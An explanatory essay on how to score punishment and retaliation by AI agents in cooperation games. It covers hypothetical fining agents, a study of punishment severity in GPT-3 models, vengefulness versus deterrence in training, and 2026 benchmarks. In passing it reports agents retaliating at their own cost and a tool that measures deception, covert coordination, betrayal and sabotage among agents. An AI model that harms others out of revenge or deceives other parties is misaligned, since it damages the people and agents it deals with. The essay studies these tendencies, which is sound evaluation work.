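The two agents tie whatever weight the evaluator gives to a fine. Both score 70 + 40 = 110 if fines count as cooperative and 70 − 40 = 30 if fines count against them.

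Agents A and B give their partners different incentives. Suppose defecting gains a partner 12 points and a fine takes away 15, as in the earlier example. A partner who will meet agent A again loses 3 points overall by defecting. Agent B fines a partner who will be ahead whether or not he defects, and never fines one who will be behind either way, so both gain 12 points by defecting. Agent B deters only partners who would be ahead if they defected but not if they cooperated.

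The tie also depends on whom the agents happen to meet. If 10 of the 40 poorer cooperators had defected instead, agent A would have imposed 50 fines and agent B still 40, so A would have looked more punitive though neither agent had changed.

Separate scores distinguish the two agents. Agent A fines all 40 of the defectors it can deter, none of the 10 it can't, and no cooperators. Agent B fines half of the defectors it can deter, all 10 of those it can't, and cooperators 20% of the time. Evaluators should also check whether the fines stop once the target complies, because a partner who defects once and then cooperates may stay ahead for several rounds, and agent B would keep fining him.

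The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly proposes breaking cooperative behaviour in general into smaller tendencies, measuring each one, and studying separately how each affects the outcome when agents interact. Anyone choosing between two agents must still weigh the scores against each other, but the weights can depend on the job. A tendency to fine cooperators matters most in an open market full of strangers, while the ability to deter matters more in a long relationship with someone tempted to cheat.

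### How harsh a punishment should be

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, made an early attempt to score punishment by its severity. They collected scenarios in which someone had broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification. Each scenario offered a harsh, a proportionate and a lenient punishment. In one scenario, a knight breaks his oath to obey the ruler of a small kingdom, who must then decide what to do with him. People wrote 94 of the usable scenarios and a version of GPT-3 wrote 294.

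Chan and colleagues counted both lenient and proportionate punishments as cooperative, though they acknowledged that a lenient punishment may not deter harm. They reasoned that a harsh punishment does more damage than deterrence requires. Larger versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions were more likely to recommend the proportionate punishment. But in seven of nine test conversations, one of these models first recommended the lenient punishment.

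Across the games, telling the models whether the parties would meet again made no significant difference. These models are old, and some newer ones respond clearly to the end of a game. But the finding illustrates why proportionality isn't enough for punishment to count as cooperative, because an agent can choose a proportionate punishment without considering whether it will deter anyone. The three options differed only in severity, so the test didn't measure what a model would give up to punish.

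Proportionality is also hard to judge. When Chan and colleagues checked punishment scenarios that paid reviewers had approved, 30% contained errors, and half of the reviewers' mistakes involved wrongly accepting a punishment as lenient. A punishment can also be proportionate to different things. The free rider in the earlier example gained 12 points by contributing nothing and deprived the other three players of 8 each, or 24 in total. A fine proportionate to the harm would be 24, but a fine slightly above 12 is enough to deter him if he is certain to pay it. If he has only a probability $q$ of paying, the fine has to exceed

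$$\frac{12}{q}$$

which is 24 when $q$ is one half. An evaluator should therefore say what a proportionate fine is proportionate to, and how likely the offender was to escape.

### Discouraging vengefulness without losing deterrence

A developer would probably prefer agent A, but training a model to behave like A is harder than training it never to punish. Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness, which means valuing harm to wrongdoers for its own sake, from punishing for its effects. One of their open questions is which punishment policies would discourage vengefulness while preserving the ability to deter. They suspect training may favour vengefulness because a simple wish to hurt cheats could be easier to learn than a strategy that weighs the consequences of each punishment. They also cite a 2019 review by Jackson and others, which found that people often take revenge in ways that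 make little sense as deterrence.

Developers could train a model on pairs of cases that differ only in whether a fine could deter anyone, and reward it for paying to impose the fine only when it could deter. But a partner who knows how this model works could safely cheat in the last round, when they would still expect a fine from a vengeful model. Two players who expect this cheating may have less reason to cooperate in the round before.

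Agreements made in advance can solve this problem without relying on a wish to hurt anyone. In CoopEval's contract games, the models proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did, so a defector might have to compensate the others. Contracts brought average payoffs to 80% of the way to full cooperation, compared with 59% for repeated play. Unlike a fine, such a payment doesn't reduce the players' total payoff. Contracts work only if something enforces them, so an agent dealing with strangers where nothing does would still need another way to deter cheats, and refusing to deal with them again is often the option that requires the least sacrifice.

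### What benchmarks from 2026 score

None of CoopEval's mechanisms lets a player give up points to take points from another. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own points. They then score it by its average payoff, by its payoff after more successful models have spread through the population, and by a ranking based on how much players would gain by switching models. An agent therefore gets credit for retaliating only if it gains points by doing so. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the one-off games, performed worst overall, partly because it sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. The scores measure how well an agent does among other agents, but they can't show whether it would accept a loss to harm someone.

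*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts cooperativeness on one scale, from refusal to share or coordinate to self-sacrifice. Agents A and B share at the same rate, so they could get the same score, and a fine has no obvious place on the scale. *Fig* (2026), a tool for eliciting behaviour from groups of agents, measures cooperation, exploitation, deception, covert coordination, betrayal and sabotage, but not retaliation. It counts betrayal only if it was strategically advantageous, which would exclude an agent that broke an agreement at a loss to get even.

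*M3-BENCH* (2026) does separate punishment from cooperation. It rates the reasons agents give for their moves, giving separate scores to prosocial motives, punishment and forgiveness. These scores could help identify vengeful fines, but Sun and Zhang's attempt to steer a model towards forgiveness showed that stated reasons aren't reliable.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests whether retaliation stops. In what appears to be a market game, two agents choose how much to produce, and the researchers made one of them suddenly raise its output to 5.625. The other responded by producing 5. When the researchers then cut the first agent's output to 2.5, the second immediately returned to 3.75. However, most of the apparent retaliation was self-interest. If the price falls by one for each unit produced, as the paper's equation implies, the most profitable response to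 5.625 would have been about 4.7. By producing 5, the agent gave up about 0.1 in profit and reduced its rival's profit by about 1.8.

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), which describes how people play so that language models can simulate them, comes closest to separate scoring. It scores how often and how heavily a player punishes, how strongly the punishment targets low contributors rather than high ones, and how the player responds to being punished. These scores would distinguish agent A from an agent that fines everyone, but not from one that fines only defectors out of revenge. The profile also rates forward planning, which could help, but fines that can't deter anyone would be clearer evidence of revenge.
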